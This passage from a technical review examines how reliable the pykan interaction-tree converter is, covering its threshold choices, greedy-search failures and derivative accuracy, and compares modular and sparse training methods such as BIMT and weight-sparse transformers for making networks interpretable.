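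The command suggests a symmetry if the cosine exceeds 0.9 at more than 90% of the points. This threshold is lenient because a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If the true module is b + c, the wrong guess b + 2c has a cosine of 0.95 at every point and passes. The command can therefore rule out poor guesses, but passing the test does not establish that a guess has the right coefficients.

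### Thresholds

The MetaBox documentation lists the default thresholds. The separability tests are ten times more lenient inside plot_tree than when a user runs them alone.

| Test | Threshold in plot_tree | Default when run alone | What it determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized symmetry | 0.001 | 0.001 | Shape of the tree |
| Generalized separability | 0.1 | 0.01 | Label of any module |
| Sum or product | 0.1 | 0.01 | Label of the root |

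*KAN 2.0* gives no reason for these values. They are fixed, whereas the first version of AI Feynman tied its thresholds to the network's validation error. The same threshold therefore applies to a network with errors of 1% and one with errors of 0.001%, although the less accurate network's derivatives are likely to be noisier. *KAN 2.0* does warn that the resulting tree can depend on the threshold.

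The lenient threshold can produce a wrong label. For example, the function 3 + x₁ + x₂, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, is exactly a sum and passes the test for a sum with a score of zero. The mixed derivative of its logarithm is −1/(3 + x₁ + x₂)², which has a median size of 1/9. Multiplying this by the standard deviations of the two inputs gives 0.037, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the function also passes the test for a product. The code checks for a product last and overwrites the earlier result, so the converter labels the function with a multiplication sign. With a threshold of 0.01, the label would be correct.

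The test for a sum is also sensitive to the scale of the output. On the same range of inputs, (x₁ + x₂)² has a score of 0.67, so it fails the test and gets the general label. Dividing the function by 10 lowers the score to 0.067, and the converter then labels the function a sum. PhyE2E avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each function. In pykan, users can instead rescale the output before training, as they would the inputs. The symmetry test and the other two separability tests are not affected, because they use directions, ratios or logarithms, from which a constant factor disappears.

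### Finding separable groups without a tree

A separate pykan command, detect_separability, looks for a single division of the inputs into groups whose contributions add or multiply. The tree converter does not use this command, but the command can find structure the converter misses.

The command first computes the Hessian scores. It sets the distance between two inputs to 0 if their score is at least 0.01 and to 1 otherwise, so inputs that interact are close together. It then passes the distances to *AgglomerativeClustering*, a routine in the Python library scikit-learn that repeatedly merges the closest pair of clusters. The command tries every number of groups, from one up to the number of inputs. For each number, it adds up the scores between inputs in different groups and divides by the sum of the whole score table. It keeps the largest number of groups for which this share is below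 1%. With x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆, the share is zero for three groups, but a fourth group would split one of the pairs and raise it to about a third, so the command keeps three.

The clustering can go wrong when inputs interact in a chain. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₄², the correct groups are (x₁, x₂, x₃) and x₄. But x₁ and x₃ do not interact directly, and the command measures the distance between two clusters by their most distant members. After it merges x₁ with x₂, the new cluster is at distance 1 from both x₃ and x₄. Whether it finds the right groups then depends on how it breaks the tie.

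The 1% rule can also miss interactions, because the sum of the whole table includes the diagonal, which measures curvature along single inputs. In 200x₁² + x₁x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the curvature along x₁ is so large that the interaction makes up only 0.5% of the total. The command then reports two separable inputs, although their interaction score of 0.33 is far above the threshold of 0.01. Users who already have a grouping in mind can avoid both problems with test_separability, which compares each score with the threshold directly.

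### Modules that the greedy search misses

The tree converter builds every group by adding one existing group at a time, and each intermediate set has to pass the symmetry test. It therefore misses a module of three inputs if no two of them form a module. One such function is

f = (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁) × x₄

The function depends on the first three inputs only through the value of the expression in brackets, so these inputs form a module. Its gradient with respect to them is x₄ × (x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₂). At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 3, this equals x₄ × (5, 4, 3), which lies on the same line for every value of x₄. The three inputs pass the symmetry test if a user submits them as a group.

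The search stops before that point because all six pairs of inputs fail in the first round. The gradient in x₁ and x₂ alone is x₄ × (x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₃). With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, it points along (5, 4) when x₃ = 3 and along (2, 1) when x₃ = 0. Its direction depends on x₃, so the pair fails. By the symmetry of the formula, the other two pairs among the first three inputs also fail. Pairing x₁ with x₄ fails because the ratio of their slopes depends on x₂ and x₃, and pairing x₂ or x₃ with x₄ fails for the same reason. The program therefore merges nothing and attaches the four inputs directly to the root.

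The resulting flat tree suggests that f has no modules, although f is the product of x₄ and a function of the other three inputs. AI Feynman 2.0 would test the right group because it checks all groups of up to three inputs. In pykan, detect_separability finds the split when set to look for products, because the mixed derivatives of the logarithm of f are nonzero for every pair of the first three inputs and zero for each of those inputs paired with x₄.

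A second limitation is that the tree can depend on the order of the inputs. The special rule for the last group applies only from the second round onward. Swapping x₁ and x₃ in the earlier example gives sin(x₃)/√(x₁² + x₂²). In the first round, x₁ and x₂ pass the test and form a group. The program then tries to add x₃, which passes automatically because it completes the full set. This produces one module with three inputs and no inner structure. With inputs between −1 and 1, this module also fails all the separability tests and appears as an unlabelled rectangle.

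This function differs from the one in *KAN 2.0* only in its variable names. The problem arises whenever the first round collects every input except the last into one group. A user can guard against it by running the converter again with a different input last. Reordering does not help with (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁) × x₄, because all the pairs fail in any order.

Irrelevant inputs can also distort a tree. If f does not depend on x₅, its gradient in x₁ and x₅ always lies along the x₁ axis. The two inputs therefore pass the symmetry test, and the program adds x₅ to the first group it builds, so the tree shows x₁ and x₅ as parts of one module. For KANs, the pykan command prune_input can remove such inputs first. It scores each input by tracing its contribution back through the network from the output. *KAN 2.0* describes using it on a sum of 100 squared inputs in which each term has half the weight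 of the one before. The first five inputs scored clearly higher than the rest, and the command kept only those.

### Trees from KANs and MLPs during training

*KAN 2.0* (Physical Review X, 2025) reports that the converter draws the correct trees from its example formulas, which have exact derivatives. To test the converter on trained networks, which only approximate formulas, the paper trained a KAN and an MLP on each of two functions and drew trees at successive stages of training.

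The first function was (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)². Its correct tree has two modules, one for each pair of inputs, and the root adds their outputs. Both networks reached this tree gradually, through different intermediate trees.

For the second function, sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), the trees developed in the opposite direction. Early in training, both networks appeared to be products of three functions, one for each input, which is a more separable structure than the true function has. As the fit improved, the extra separability disappeared, and both networks again ended with the correct tree. The KAN went through an intermediate structure that the MLP did not.

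The code can easily make a function of three inputs look simpler than it is. If x₁ and x₂ pass the symmetry test, the code automatically groups x₃ with them, so a single test decides whether the tree is flat. The product label then requires only scores for log|f| below the lenient threshold of 0.1.

These results support the claim that the converter does not need a KAN. The MLP has no learned curves on its edges to inspect, yet its final trees were just as accurate. The results also show that a tree from a partly trained network can have too little structure or too much, so a user should keep training until the tree stops changing.

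The experiment is a very limited test of reliability. It covers two short formulas whose structure was known in advance, and *KAN 2.0* gives no success rate over repeated runs, although it warns that the results can depend on the seed. The second formula also happens to list its inputs in an order that suits the search. The program can assemble the modules in both formulas from pairs, so neither formula tests the case in which only a larger group passes.

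### Use in later work

*KAN 2.0* uses a tree as an intermediate step toward a formula. For qvB/m, the tree of a trained KAN showed a product of separate functions, and *KAN 2.0* used this structure to design a second, simpler KAN.

*KAN-SR* (2025), a later system that uses KANs to recover formulas, takes its separability and symmetry tests directly from AI Feynman. It runs these tests on a small ordinary network, uses that network to generate a new data set for each part of a successful split, and then fits KANs to the parts. *KAN-SR* notes that the splits depend on the network's output and can therefore add to the approximation error. The tree converter avoids this problem because it tests the original network throughout and generates no new training data.

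MetaBox includes all of hypothesis.py in its code for a set of optimization problems. Its documentation repeats the pykan examples but doesn't describe using trees to analyze those problems, so the copy is not evidence that anyone has used the converter there.

*Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) finds structure in the wiring of the network instead. In one experiment, the method started with a KAN with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output. It scored the edges by their activity, removed the inactive hidden nodes, which left only one, and retrained the smaller network. The number of parameters fell from 195 to 51, and the typical error on test data fell from 0.0042 to 0.0028.

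A plain KAN with two inputs and one hidden node can compute only functions of the form F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)), because the hidden node adds two one-variable functions and the last edge applies a third. The pruned network therefore has generalized separability, the property that the tree converter tests with ratios of slopes. The lower error after retraining is evidence that this form suits the data, and this evidence required no second or third derivatives.

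## The case for modular or sparse training first

A tree shows which inputs combine, but not where in the network they combine. Advocates of modular training want to see both. They argue that ordinary training spreads each step of a computation over many neurons, so nobody can match the steps to particular parts of the network unless the training favors a modular arrangement.

### Why ordinary training hides modules

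Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trace the problem to a symmetry. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes neither the function the network computes nor the usual penalties on large weights. Ordinary training therefore does not favor placing related neurons near each other. In a brain, a long connection requires more energy, volume and time, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark conjecture that this is why brains are so modular.

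A bad ordering of neurons is easier to fix than single neurons that take part in several computations, because one can reorder the neurons afterward. Suppose a network needs two intermediate quantities, u and v. It can store u in one neuron and v in another, or it can store u + v in one and u − v in the other. The next layer can recover u and v either way, but in the second arrangement both neurons respond to both quantities, so reordering the neurons will not separate u from v.

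Ordinary networks have some modular structure. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) measured it with spectral clustering, an algorithm that cuts a graph into groups with few links between them. It also reports that a training penalty and a special choice of starting weights can each make MLPs more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) found that the clusters in pre-trained models are heavily intertwined. Adding a clusterability term to the loss made the networks more modular, and they learned smaller circuits (parts of a network that each carry out one task) that did not overlap.

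### Brain-inspired modular training

The best-known method of this kind is brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in *Seeing is Believing*. It starts by giving every neuron a position. The neurons of one layer sit at equal intervals along a horizontal line, and the layers lie one above another. A connection between neurons at horizontal positions x and x′ has the length

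d = A × |x − x′| + y

where y is the vertical distance between layers and A sets how much horizontal distance counts.

The training loss then includes a charge for every connection, equal to the size of its weight times its length:

loss = prediction error + λ × (Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|)

The first sum runs over all weights w and the second over all biases b, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A is zero, all connections between neighboring layers have the same length, and the penalty becomes L1 regularization, a standard way of pushing weights toward zero. A positive A penalizes long connections more than short ones. Liu, Gan and Tegmark used A = 2 and y = 0.1 in their experiments on formulas. If horizontal positions run from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.5 then adds 0.05 to the penalty, before multiplication by λ, when it connects two neurons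 in the same column, and 1.05 when it connects neurons at opposite ends.

Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, can get stuck with long connections. Suppose the neuron at position 0 depends on the input at position 1, and the neuron at position 1 depends on the input at position 0, each with a weight of 1. The penalty on these two connections totals 4.2. Moving the weights gradually to the nearer neurons could make the predictions worse along the way. Swapping the two neurons reduces the penalty to 0.2 at once and leaves the function unchanged.

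BIMT therefore swaps neurons every 200 training steps. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights and takes the top few, six in the experiments on formulas. It tries swapping each of these with every other neuron in its layer and keeps the swap that shortens the wiring most. It can also swap inputs with each other and outputs with each other, so related inputs end up side by side.

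Liu, Gan and Tegmark tested the method on small problems of several kinds:

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with no inputs in common | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Regression from examples in a transformer's input | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
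| Classifying points in two interlocking crescents | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplying permutations of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The tasks with formulas are the closest to interaction trees. One network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two disconnected parts, one for each formula. Another learned x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one of its layers had just three active neurons, which computed the three squares. The distance formula was

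√((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

In the third hidden layer, only one neuron remained active, and its value closely followed the sum under the square root.

Networks this sparse are simple enough to write out by hand. In the first example, Liu, Gan and Tegmark found that the network approximates x² on the range from −1 to 1 by

−1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

where σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of ReLU. With these rounded coefficients, the expression gives 0.98 at x = 1 but only 0.83 at x = −1. The approximation is readable but rough.

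Liu, Gan and Tegmark describe the overall drop in performance as absent or modest, which is fair for the classification tasks. But on the distance formula, the mean squared error rose about elevenfold, so the typical error more than tripled, from about 0.011 to 0.036. This formula has the kind of nested structure that a tree should display, and tests for separability depend on an accurate fit.

Penalizing distance can produce modules where L1 regularization alone does not. On the pair of formulas x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃, L1 regularization alone gave a fairly sparse network without visible modules. BIMT gave two parallel modules and a lower test loss than L1 regularization, though a slightly higher one than ordinary training.

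On addition modulo 59, the wiring showed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to majority voting, but a plain majority vote among three would survive the loss of one voter, so each module probably contributes part of the answer.

### Recurrent networks and circuit discovery

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied BIMT to recurrent networks, whose hidden layer receives its own previous output at every time step. They placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20-by-20 grid and trained the network on 20 simple cognitive tasks modeled on animal experiments. They then grouped the neurons by the tasks in which each was active. These groups are defined by activity inside the network, so they are not functional modules in the input-output sense.

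About 100 neurons mattered, and neurons from the same group tended to be neighbors. Liu, Khona and colleagues counted the neurons that had no member of their own group among the eight surrounding neurons, and computed how far each group spread across the grid. They compared both measures with those for 10,000 random rearrangements of the same neurons. The BIMT network was clearly more clustered than the random layouts, while networks with L1 regularization or no penalty looked random.

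That contrast is weak evidence. Nothing in L1 or ordinary training depends on a neuron's position, so those networks were almost bound to look random. A fairer comparison would have swapped their neurons after training. The trade-off between accuracy and sparsity is more informative. On the grid, BIMT networks needed fewer active neurons and less wiring than L1 networks for the same error. When the hidden neurons were arranged on a line instead, the two methods did about equally well, both on the 20 tasks and on a harder set of 84. BIMT thus produced spatial order without losing accuracy, but it did not always produce sparser networks than L1.

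*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether BIMT makes a network easier for software to analyze. Nainani trained MLPs to recognize handwritten digits and then searched for the neurons that detect circles. The search used activation patching, in which the network processes an image of a 3 while one neuron takes the value it had for an 8, which contains closed circles. If the output moves toward the output for the 8, the neuron probably helps to detect circles. The most influential neurons in each layer make up the circuit. A second search used images of 4 and 9 to find neurons that detect straight lines.

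| Training method | Output gap, circles | Output gap, lines | Sparsity of circle circuit | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |

The output gap is the difference between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, so a smaller gap is better. BIMT had the smallest gap on both tasks, but plain L1 regularization achieved most of the same improvement over ordinary training. For straight lines, the difference between BIMT and L1 was far smaller than the margins of error. For circles, the search was less than 2% faster than in an unpenalized network, and the swaps increased training memory by almost half.

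Nainani calculated the margins by resampling images, using one trained network for each method, so they do not include variation between training runs. He also points out that a network forced to be very sparse may end up with neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, in which case a small circuit would not be interpretable.

### Newer work on sparse and modular weights

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error. Their agents moved through small grids to reach a goal or a key. The penalty again grew with distance, but was roughly log(1 + d|w|) instead of d|w|. This penalizes two weights of size 1 more than one weight of size 2 at the same distance, which encourages fewer, stronger connections.

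The networks developed separate modules for movement along different axes. Soligo and colleagues found these modules with an automatic clustering algorithm and tested them by overwriting their weights. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a less heavily penalized network, disabling one module reduced moves along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other reduced its moves by only 42%.

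At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two environments with moving obstacles, but by just 0.8% in the one with keys. The networks also had fewer parameters, by about 90% or more. In the video game Pong, the sparse wiring showed that the agent relied on its opponent's position, an approach that would fail against an opponent with a different strategy. Soligo and colleagues retrained the agent without that input and saw only a minor drop in performance. They could also have found this flaw without reading the wiring, by varying the opponent's position and watching the agent's actions.

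*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) supports the idea that distance matters as well as sparsity. Its networks with a distance cost kept becoming more modular as the penalty grew stronger, while modularity in the networks without that cost seemed to peak at a weaker penalty.

The largest measured gains in readability come from language models in which most weights are exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and gradually reduced the number of entries they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

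For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" removed neurons and channels until the smallest circuit that still performed well was left. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this record to the end of the string.

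Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so understanding the circuit in one network helped to predict the behavior of networks trained differently.

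The disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that the method will ever scale to the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps between their internal states. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark changed the ordinary model's output as expected.

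Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later tested single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is import or from." They then checked on new text whether zeroing the weight changed predictions where the rule applied and made little difference elsewhere. Such a rule held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of the models from Gao and colleagues.

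A second comparison used a sparse and an ordinary model with the same architecture and training text. The share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. In Pythia-70m, another ordinary language model, it was 0.4%. Part of the difference arises because few individual weights in an ordinary model have a large effect, which makes their roles hard to detect. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge.

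Two papers from 2026 complicate the claim that ordinary training fails to produce modules. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) found that modules also specialize under dense training if they compete as they do under sparse training. But the densely trained modules depend on one another, while sparse training produces modules that work individually.

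Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have been wrong to look for modules among individual neurons. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to find one part of the hidden layer for each of two tasks. Their score is high if removing a part harms its own task but not the other. In networks with tanh activations, dividing the neurons by how much they contributed to each task scored 0.00, and a search for a better division reached 0.08. Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates, so that each part could consist of mixtures of neurons, raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map reached 0.47.

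The modules existed without any modular training, which contradicts the claim that ordinary networks lack them. But the result also supports the case for modular training, because nobody could have seen the modules by looking at neurons. Swapping neurons would not have helped, because a swap changes only their order. Saha and colleagues also had to know which two tasks they wanted to separate before they could fit the rotation, whereas BIMT doesn't require this knowledge.

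### Modular structure in KANs

The pykan software has tools for both finding and imposing modules. Its auto_swap command uses the swapping step of BIMT without the penalty. The command rearranges the neurons of an already trained network, so it can reveal existing clusters but cannot create any.

The two experiments with bits in the first section used this command. In *KAN 2.0*, swapping exposed the modules of the parity task in both the KAN and the MLP, with a simpler structure in the KAN, but only the KAN clearly showed the hierarchy of majority votes. One would expect this result if the MLP had mixed several majorities in the same neurons, as in the example with u + v and u − v.

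Majority voting is also a case where the wiring can show something the tree converter's tests cannot. The inputs are 0 or 1, so the data do not determine the network's slopes between those values. Generalized symmetry also becomes trivial, because one number can encode any group of bits. For instance, x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ has a different value for each of the eight settings of three bits.

A stricter test that uses only inputs and outputs would still work. It sorts the eight settings of x₁, x₂ and x₃ by how the output then depends on the other six bits. The settings fall into two classes, majority ones and majority zeros, so one bit is enough to represent the group. The settings of x₁ and x₂ alone fall into three classes, because two zeros or two ones settle the majority and a tie leaves it to x₃. The test requires the output for all 512 combinations of the nine bits, but no information about the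 wiring.

Another pykan option, sparse_init, gives a KAN few connections from the start. *KAN 2.0* recommends it for recovering formulas, since most formulas correspond to sparse KANs. Its example is

q(E + vB sin θ)

For this formula, a sparsely initialized KAN already resembled the final network and needed only small adjustments, whereas a densely connected one would have needed long training to remove the unnecessary edges. The sparse start was therefore more convenient, but the example does not show that it leads to a more accurate network or a better tree.

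Users can also impose modules directly. The `module` command keeps the connections within a chosen group of nodes and deletes those between the group and the rest. For a product of four one-variable functions, the user isolates three inputs with one call each, which leaves the fourth on its own. For a function of the form h(f(x₁, x₂), g(x₃, x₄)), the user keeps the two pairs of inputs separate for the first two layers and combines them later.

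Imposing modules on a network assumes a grouping of its inputs, and drawing the network as a tree cannot test that assumption. If the network keeps x₁ and x₂ separate from x₃ and x₄ until the last stage, its function has the assumed grouping regardless of the data. A wrong grouping shows up only as a larger error on test data. The same applies to models that are separable by construction.

### Why rewiring cannot change a tree

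The results so far concern how easily people or programs can read a network's interior. An interaction tree doesn't depend on the interior, because the converter's tests use only the function and its derivatives. Two networks that compute the same function therefore produce the same tree, even if their wiring differs.

For example, consider two networks for x₁² + x₂², each with two hidden neurons that square whatever they receive:

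Separate wiring: (x₁)² + (x₂)²

Mixed wiring: ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

With separate wiring, each neuron has one input, and a diagram of the network shows two modules. If the wiring is mixed, each neuron has both inputs, and the diagram shows no modules however the neurons are ordered. But multiplying out the squares in the mixed network gives +x₁x₂ from one neuron and −x₁x₂ from the other, which cancel to leave x₁² + x₂².

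The test for a sum gives the same result for separate and mixed wiring, so the converter draws a sum of x₁ and x₂ in either case. With separate wiring, the mixed derivative is zero because no neuron combines the inputs. It is also zero with mixed wiring, because one neuron contributes 1 and the other contributes −1, which cancel. Likewise, a network for sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²) could compute x₂² + x₃² with either wiring, and x₂ and x₃ would form the same module.

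The example also shows why ordinary training can leave modules hidden. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For the first layer, this sum is 2 with both wirings, so weight decay favors neither. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the absolute values, which is 2 for separate wiring and about 2.83 for mixed wiring, so it favors the separate wiring. Penalties that encourage sparsity can therefore reveal modules that weight decay leaves hidden.

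Neuron swapping can never improve a tree because it doesn't change the function, but a penalty during training can lead to a different one.

### How modular training could still help

Modular training could make a tree more accurate by making errors less harmful. Suppose that training gets the two output weights in the example slightly wrong, at 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1. The two networks then compute

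Separate wiring: 1.1x₁² + 0.9x₂²

Mixed wiring: x₁² + x₂² + 0.2x₁x₂

The first is still a sum, but the second contains an interaction that the true function lacks. With both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the second has a score of 0.067, which passes plot_tree's lenient threshold but fails the standalone test's stricter one. Separability depends on contributions cancelling precisely in a network with mixed wiring, but not in one with separate wiring.

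The same property can produce a false result. If the true function contains a weak interaction, a strong penalty may remove the connections that represent it. The network then computes an exact sum, and no choice of threshold can recover the interaction. BIMT's higher loss on the distance formula shows that its penalty can change the fitted function considerably, but it doesn't show whether that change would have altered a tree.

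Modular or sparse training might also let users match a tree's modules to neurons. In the BIMT network for the distance formula, a single neuron represents the quantity under the square root. The formula's tree first groups x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, then joins the pairs at the root by generalized separability. The neuron represents the sum that the root's outer function takes as input. In a densely wired network, the same sum might be represented only by a combination of many neurons. The tree would be just as correct, but a user would not know which part of the network to inspect or change.

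This matters to anyone who wants to intervene in a network, as Soligo and colleagues did when they disabled movement along one axis. It also matters when several parts of a network contribute to one result. The three modules for addition modulo 59 all receive the same two numbers, so a tree with those numbers as its leaves could not show the modules. A scientist who wants to know how the inputs of a physical system combine does not need these details of the network.

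The tree results do not show that modular training has to come first. In *KAN 2.0*, a KAN and an MLP both yielded the correct tree for two short formulas, as the previous section described, and the paper mentions no modular training for either. The MLP whose wiring was not visible on majority voting belongs to the same class of networks.

In the qvB/m example from the previous section, the tree even comes before the modular network. The tree of a large KAN with no modules imposed shows a product of four factors. The user then trains a second KAN on the same data, with a separate module for each input. Each module contains a function of one variable, which the software can match to a known expression, here q, v, B or 1/m. The second network also provides a check on the tree, because it could not fit the data as well as the first if the split were wrong.

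None of the studies of modular or sparse training described here drew interaction trees from their networks, and *KAN 2.0* did not compare trees from penalized and unpenalized versions of the same network. An experiment connecting the two lines of work would train identical networks on formulas with known trees, using ordinary training, L1 regularization and BIMT, and repeat each with many seeds. It should compare networks with equal test error, since a worse fit could otherwise hide a gain from sparsity. For each method, it would count the correct trees and record the range of thresholds over which they stay correct. The example with mixed wiring suggests that sparse networks would tolerate stricter thresholds. On formulas with weak interactions, they might lose real branches of the tree.

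## Whether a good fit gives trustworthy derivatives

Training compares a network's outputs with the data, but the tree converter's tests use the network's derivatives. Two functions can have nearly the same values but very different slopes and curvatures. *KAN 2.0* warns that its tests may therefore not be robust.

### A small ripple with a large curvature

Suppose the true function is x₁² + x₂², with both inputs between −1 and 1, and a network has learned

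x₁² + x₂² + ε sin((x₁ + x₂)/ε), with ε = 0.01

The sine lies between −1 and 1, so the network's output is never off by more than 0.01. But each differentiation multiplies the ripple by 1/ε. The mixed second derivative, which should be zero, is

−(1/ε) sin((x₁ + x₂)/ε)

and reaches 100. Making the ripple smaller and finer improves the fit and makes the curvature worse:

| Largest error in | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
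|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed second derivative | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mixed third derivative | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With ε = 0.01, the converter's score for a sum is about 24, above its threshold of 0.1, so it would not label this function a sum.

The ripple barely affects the four-corner test. Each corner is off by at most 0.01, so the result is within 0.04 of zero. In AI Feynman's version, with the fixed corner at (0, 0), the mismatch is 1.6% of the typical output. The network's error is 0.9%, which puts the cut-off at 9%, so the function passes as a sum.

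*KAN 2.0* illustrates the problem with a ripple in one variable, f(x) + ε sin(x/ε). A ripple in x₁ alone leaves the mixed derivatives of f unchanged, so a sum still passes the test for a sum. But the ripple can make a product fail its test, which also uses first derivatives. For example, adding ε sin(x₁/ε) to x₁x₂ changes the slope along x₁ by up to 1, so the mixed derivative of the logarithm is no longer close to zero.

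*KAN 2.0* replies that such extreme cases are unlikely in practice, but accepts that the tests need a smooth network. The reply is reasonable for a ripple this fine, because a hidden node in an MLP would need input weights of about 100 to produce it. But much milder errors are enough to fail the tests. A ripple of height 0.001 in x₁ + x₂, with seven waves across the range of each input, raises the score for a sum to 0.11. This error is about 0.1% of the typical output, no larger than the errors of some networks that Udrescu and Tegmark used.

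The symmetry test, which determines the shape of the tree, has a stricter threshold of 0.001. In x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the inputs x₁ and x₂ should pass as a group. Adding a ripple in x₁ + x₃ of height 0.001, with only two waves across each input's range, gives them a score of roughly 0.002, so they fail.

### ReLU networks and splines

A ReLU network has the opposite problem. Its second derivatives are zero at almost every point (see the first section), so it passes the test for a sum whatever it has learned. It also passes every symmetry test, because its gradient is constant on each linear piece and so cannot change direction with the other inputs.

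The converter therefore puts all the inputs of a ReLU network into one group and draws a tree with no inner modules. If the network has learned x₁x₂, the converter also mislabels the product as a sum. The test for a sum gives a score of zero, while the test for a product gives about 1.8, because the mixed derivative is zero and can't cancel the product of the slopes.

Smoothing the network after training may not help. Replacing max(0, z) with log(1 + exp(100z))/100 rounds off the corner, but in the network for |x₁ + x₂|, the mixed derivative is then large only in a narrow band around the fold. It averages about 1 over the square from −1 to 1 but is below 0.01 at 90% of the points. The converter uses the median, which is practically zero, so it would still label the function a sum. Udrescu and colleagues avoided the problem by training with tanh, which is smooth everywhere.

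KANs fall between these cases. *kan package*, the documentation for pykan, describes each edge function as the sum of a fixed base function and a spline made of polynomials of order k. The usual cubic splines (k = 3) have continuous second derivatives, but their third derivatives jump wherever two pieces meet. The test for generalized separability needs third derivatives. These exist at almost every sample point, so the code returns a value, but it may be inaccurate.

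In standard spline theory, a spline approximation loses accuracy with each differentiation. *KAN 2.0* reports that when cubic splines approximate a known formula, the mean squared error falls as N⁻⁸, where N is the number of grid intervals. The typical error in the values therefore falls as N⁻⁴, and each differentiation increases the error by a factor proportional to N. A grid ten times finer makes the values 10,000 times more accurate, but the second derivatives only 100 times and the third derivatives only 10 times. Raising the spline degree k from 3 to 4 would make the third derivatives continuous.

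These rates apply to exact data. When the data are noisy, a finer grid can make the derivatives worse, because it lets the spline follow the noise more closely. A wiggle of height δ between grid points a distance h apart has a second derivative of around δ/h². For the same δ, a grid ten times finer makes that derivative 100 times larger.

The theorem behind KANs gives no reason to expect their derivatives to be reliable. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) studies approximations that must match a function's derivatives as well as its values. It finds Kolmogorov's construction poorly suited to this, because its one-variable functions have irregularities that cancel only when the functions are combined. This does not show that practical KANs, which use smooth splines, have unreliable derivatives.

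A KAN's wiring can ensure that some results hold even when its edge functions wiggle. For example, a plain KAN with two inputs and one hidden node always has generalized separability. But if its outer function should be a straight line and wiggles instead, the network no longer computes a sum.

### Experiments on derivative accuracy

Khoo, Low and Bressan (2023), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, tested how well different calculations detect additive separability in trained networks. They built 3,744 functions of two or three variables from pieces such as sin(n), exp(n) and n², and half of these functions were additively separable. For each function, they trained an MLP with two hidden layers and a smooth activation, softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), on random points between −3 and 3.

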